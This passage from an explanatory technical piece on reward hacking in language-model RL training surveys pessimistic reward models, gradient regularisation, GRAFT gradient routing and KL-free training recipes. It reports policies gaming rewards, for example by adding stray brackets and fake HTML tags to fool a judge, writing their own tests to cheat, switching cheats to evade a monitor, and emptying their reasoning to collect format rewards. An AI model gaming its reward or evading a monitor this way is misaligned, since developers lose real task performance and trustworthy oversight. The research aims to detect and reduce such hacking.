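At each step, best-of-n sampling picks the responses that the current reward model scores highest, and the first part of the formula lowers their scores relative to those of the reference policy's responses. The second part, with weight w, keeps the reward model consistent with people's choices. Marking down a good response that labellers have often preferred would reduce that consistency, but marking down an exploit that appears in no comparison has almost no effect on it, so the exploit's score falls.

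On the Reddit summaries, best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic reward model beat the human-written summary 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward model. Best-of-n can't move far from the reference policy, so that result alone doesn't show that the KL penalty is unnecessary. Xu and colleagues provide stronger evidence by also training a policy using PPO without the penalty. It ended at a high KL divergence and did about as well as or better than DPO and χPO. On a film-review task with a known true reward, it did significantly better than the alternatives.

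The theoretical guarantee applies to best-of-n policies, not PPO, and ensures only that they match policies covered by the comparisons. The difference between best-of-n and PPO matters for rare exploits. Fine-tuning lowers the scores of responses that appear among the n samples, which will rarely include an exploit that the reference policy produces once in a million tries. The exploit's score falls only if the reward model generalises from similar responses, while a long PPO run has many more chances to find it.

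### Sharp optima and gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and try to steer training toward responses that it scores accurately. They argue that reward hacking often sits at a sharp optimum, where a small change in the response would lose most of the reward. For example, a judge might accept a wrong answer because of odd formatting and reject the same answer without it. People's opinion of an answer shouldn't depend on such details, so a sharp optimum in the proxy reward is a sign of error.

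Their proof turns this into a bound. Assume that the true reward of two responses a distance δ apart can differ by at most L · δ. Let P be the probability that two responses from the policy are within δ of each other and yet have proxy rewards more than K apart, with K larger than L · δ. Then the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's responses exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

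2 · (σ(K) − σ(L · δ))² · P

With K = 3, L · δ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. The rest of the argument connects P to training. If small changes to the policy's parameters barely reduce its reward, the proxy reward must be fairly flat around the policy's responses, so steep pairs are unlikely.

To find such flat regions, gradient regularisation subtracts a penalty for steepness:

E[r(x, y)] − γ · ‖∇J‖²

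Here ∇J is the gradient of the average proxy reward with respect to the policy's parameters, ‖∇J‖ is its length (the gradient norm), and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two hills are both 3 units high, but one rises over a horizontal distance of 10 units and the other over 1 unit. Their average gradients are 0.3 and 3, so the penalty is 100 times as large on the steeper hill.

Computing the gradient of this penalty exactly would be expensive, so the researchers approximate it with two ordinary gradients. Writing L(φ) for the training loss at parameters φ (minus the average reward), each update is

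g = ∇L(φ), g′ = ∇L(φ + ε · g)

φ ← φ − η · [g + (γ/2) · (g′ − g)/ε]

where η is the learning rate and ε a small number. The method takes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, takes the gradient again and uses the difference to estimate how fast the slope is changing. Both gradients use the same responses. In one experiment, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, and regularisation lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, so the whole step took only about 1% longer.

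The table compares the results with those of a KL penalty. For general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences, and the figures are win rates against reference answers. For the school mathematics problems, the figures are test-set accuracy. One set of mathematics runs used a rule to check the answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5.

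| Reward and policy size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
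| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation did best in every row, without any KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each method separately, which makes the comparison fairer. But GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results in the first three rows, so errors in its judgements wouldn't show up in those win rates. The advantage over a KL penalty was clearest with less accurate reward models. With the most accurate one, resetting the reference policy did slightly better.

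With the judge and no regularisation, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to add excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores kept climbing after true accuracy began to fall, and the gradient norm rose as the hacking began. Many training programs already record this norm, so it can serve as a warning sign with little extra work. However, a rise doesn't always indicate hacking. In the researchers' runs with resets, the norm also jumped just after each reset, while the reward was climbing quickly.

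Those runs help explain why resets can work as a remedy, even though k rounds at β have the same optimum as one run at β/k. After each reset, the gradient norm rose, then fell once the reward had levelled off. The sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error on the policy's responses fell with it, so the policy began the next round with a more accurate reward model. This suggests waiting until some time after the reward stops improving before resetting. On the Reddit summaries, resets raised the win rate from 62% to 78% and from 69% to 76% for two Pythia models, and from 54% to 70% for the smaller of two Qwen models. The larger Qwen model stayed at about 82%. Adding resets to DPO made little difference.

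The theory matches practice less closely than the results do. It assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy samples them from a normal distribution, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. It also requires a measure of distance under which the true reward changes gradually. This requirement may fail for mathematics problems, where one wrong digit can make a correct answer worthless.

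Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a proxy reward could have a maximum that is flat but wrong. Gradient regularisation might then steer the policy toward it, and the small gradient norm would look reassuring. They didn't see this happen, but common exploits could plausibly create such a maximum. For example, a reward model that overrates length gives high scores to many similar long answers, and shortening one slightly would barely lower its score.

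### Removing detected hacks without penalising them

When a monitor's output affects the reward, the policy learns to produce exploits that the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT to avoid this. GRAFT adds two sets of new neurons to the policy. Ordinary responses update both sets, but responses that the monitor flags update only one, which the developer deletes after training. Flagged responses keep their full reward, so the policy gains nothing by evading the monitor.

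In their main test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved arithmetic puzzles by submitting code and its own test, and the monitor could recognise only one of three ways to cheat. When the researchers penalised flagged responses, the model stopped using that method but cheated in another way about 26% of the time. With GRAFT, cheating of every kind fell to almost zero after the deletion, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. In the full method, the model also trained on programming problems where these cheats were impossible. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in their accompanying post, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, that the experiments cover only small models and simple monitors.

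### Recipes with no reference penalty

Many developers who train models to reason and use tools no longer penalise distance from a reference policy. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model for coding and agent work, removes the KL term from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert's lecture, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses no KL penalty and doesn't keep a reference policy.

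In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) also train with β = 0, teaching small open models to carry out tasks through a computer's command line. Lambert, a co-author, says in the lecture that when the team tested a small KL penalty, it made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it. To stabilise training, the team instead computed the model's output layer at higher numerical precision, sampled 32 responses per prompt instead of 8, and made the machines that run the tasks more reliable. Fixing the machines could determine whether a run collapsed after 300 steps or continued smoothly to 1,000. The recipe raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks.

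Dropping the penalty doesn't always work, even when answers can be checked. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that runs without the penalty easily collapsed, and that a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The policy also learned to collect the reward for correct formatting while leaving its reasoning section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, it sometimes repeated the formatting tags instead of reasoning.

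### Fewer errors to exploit

The main argument for these recipes is that a program checking an answer makes fewer mistakes than a reward model. If the reward is right about every response, the exponential factor exp(r/β) gives extra weight only to good ones, and a small β does not harm quality. Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics runs fit this argument. With a rule as the reward, training without regularisation did better than with a KL penalty.

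Checkable tasks still contain errors. Ivison and colleagues asked a language model to review the 14,601 tasks they had generated. It judged 76.4% of the automatic checks too weak to confirm a correct solution and found that another 10.9% of tasks gave the answer away. It found only 7.7% free of faults. The same model then repaired the checks or task files, and the team dropped the tasks it couldn't fix. Training on the result raised the score on a lighter version of the benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%. They think the repairs made it harder for the policy to rely on shortcuts. The repaired tasks weren't reviewed again, so some faults probably remain.

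### Staying close without a penalty

Another argument is that reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's *RL's Razor* (2026), described in Lambert's lecture, found that when many policies solve a new task, training on a model's own samples tends to reach those with a low KL divergence from the original. Supervised training on answers from another source moves the model further and makes it forget more. In a small controlled experiment, a curve fitted to the divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, though the fit was weaker for language models.

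The idealised training run from earlier shows why. With no penalty, each response's log-ratio grows at a rate equal to its reward, apart from a shared constant. If correct answers earn 1 and all others earn 0, every correct answer becomes more common by the same factor. If the reference policy is right with probability p, the run approaches a policy that is always right and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Its divergence is log(1/p), the lowest possible for a policy that is always right. For p = 25%, this divergence is 1.39 nats. Always giving one particular correct answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time would have a divergence of 4.61 nats.

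This closeness depends on the reward giving all good answers the same score. A reward model scores nearly every response differently, so without a penalty the same idealised run ends with the single highest-scoring response, however rare it was at the start. In the three-response example, that response is the exploit, at 6.9 nats. Training still finds the nearest policy that maximises the reward, but this does not prevent reward hacking when the reward model mistakenly gives a bad response the highest score.

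### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

The new recipes drop the reference penalty but still limit the difference between the policy being updated and the one that generated the responses. In large systems, the two differ because generation runs on separate software with slightly different arithmetic, and because updates continue while long tasks are still in progress. Lambert says this mismatch, rather than drift from the starting model, now causes most of the trouble in training agents. In the TMax experiments, training was stable on tasks with fewer than 5 turns and became increasingly unstable on tasks with more than 10.

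*GLM-5* compares a token's probability in the training software with its probability in the generation software and ignores the token if the ratio is below 1/2 or above 2. TMax's algorithm uses the difference between the two probabilities instead, with a threshold of 0.1. A token with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0003 fails only the ratio test, while one with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.65 fails only the difference test.

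Neither rule limits the total distance from the reference policy, because the point of comparison moves with the policy. If an exploit becomes 5% more common at each update, no single step looks unusual, but after 200 updates the exploit is about 17,000 times as common. A response that began at one in 100,000 then makes up about 17% of the output. These limits keep the gradient accurate, so if the reward is wrong, they help the policy optimise the wrong objective more steadily.

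### When the reward is a model or a judge

Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments kept the questions and the policy the same and changed only the reward. Without regularisation, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy nearly doubled its accuracy when a rule checked its answers, but lost almost all of its accuracy when a small judge checked them. Adding a KL penalty made almost no difference with the rule, but turned the loss into a gain with the judge. The success of training without a KL penalty (β = 0) on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence that it is safe with a reward model or a judge, even when the judge can see the correct answer.

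A judge that only accepts or rejects is a partial exception. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 25% of the time and produces an exploit, a wrong answer the judge accepts, 0.1% of the time. In the idealised run, correct answers and exploits grow by the same factor, so exploits end up as only 0.4% of responses. On a harder problem, with the same exploit rate but only 0.01% correct answers, exploits end up as 91%. A KL penalty would slow the growth of both but leave exploits ten times as common as correct answers at every β, since both earn the same reward. The developer would need a better judge or easier problems. This is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' experiments, in which every exploit that took hold did so on hard problems.

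*GLM-5* is trained with several kinds of reward. Its reasoning stage uses binary verdicts from judge models and other evaluation systems. A later stage, for conversation and writing, combines rules, reward models and language models that write evaluations. The report describes the reward models as more prone to hacking and the written evaluations as more robust but noisier. This later stage also uses answers written by people to counter the wordy, formulaic style that training on model output tends to produce.

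The final training stage brings back a form of KL control. Checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers, and the reward for each token is the log of the ratio of its probability under the teacher to its probability under the policy. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this reward equals the negative KL divergence of the policy from the teacher. This stage is meant to recover abilities that were damaged in the stages after those checkpoints. Since the teachers have also been through reinforcement learning, it would also preserve any exploits they had learned.

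Gradient regularisation and pessimistic reward models are the best-supported ways to train on a learned reward without a KL penalty, but the evidence comes from a few tasks, and Ackermann and colleagues' largest policy had 3 billion parameters. Even on tasks with checkable answers, developers who drop the penalty may limit how far the policy moves from the reference by choosing when to stop training. Ivison and colleagues, who set β = 0, tested each run every 100 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best score on the lighter benchmark, partly because some runs collapsed later. Testing checkpoints in this way would be a sensible precaution for other developers who set β = 0.
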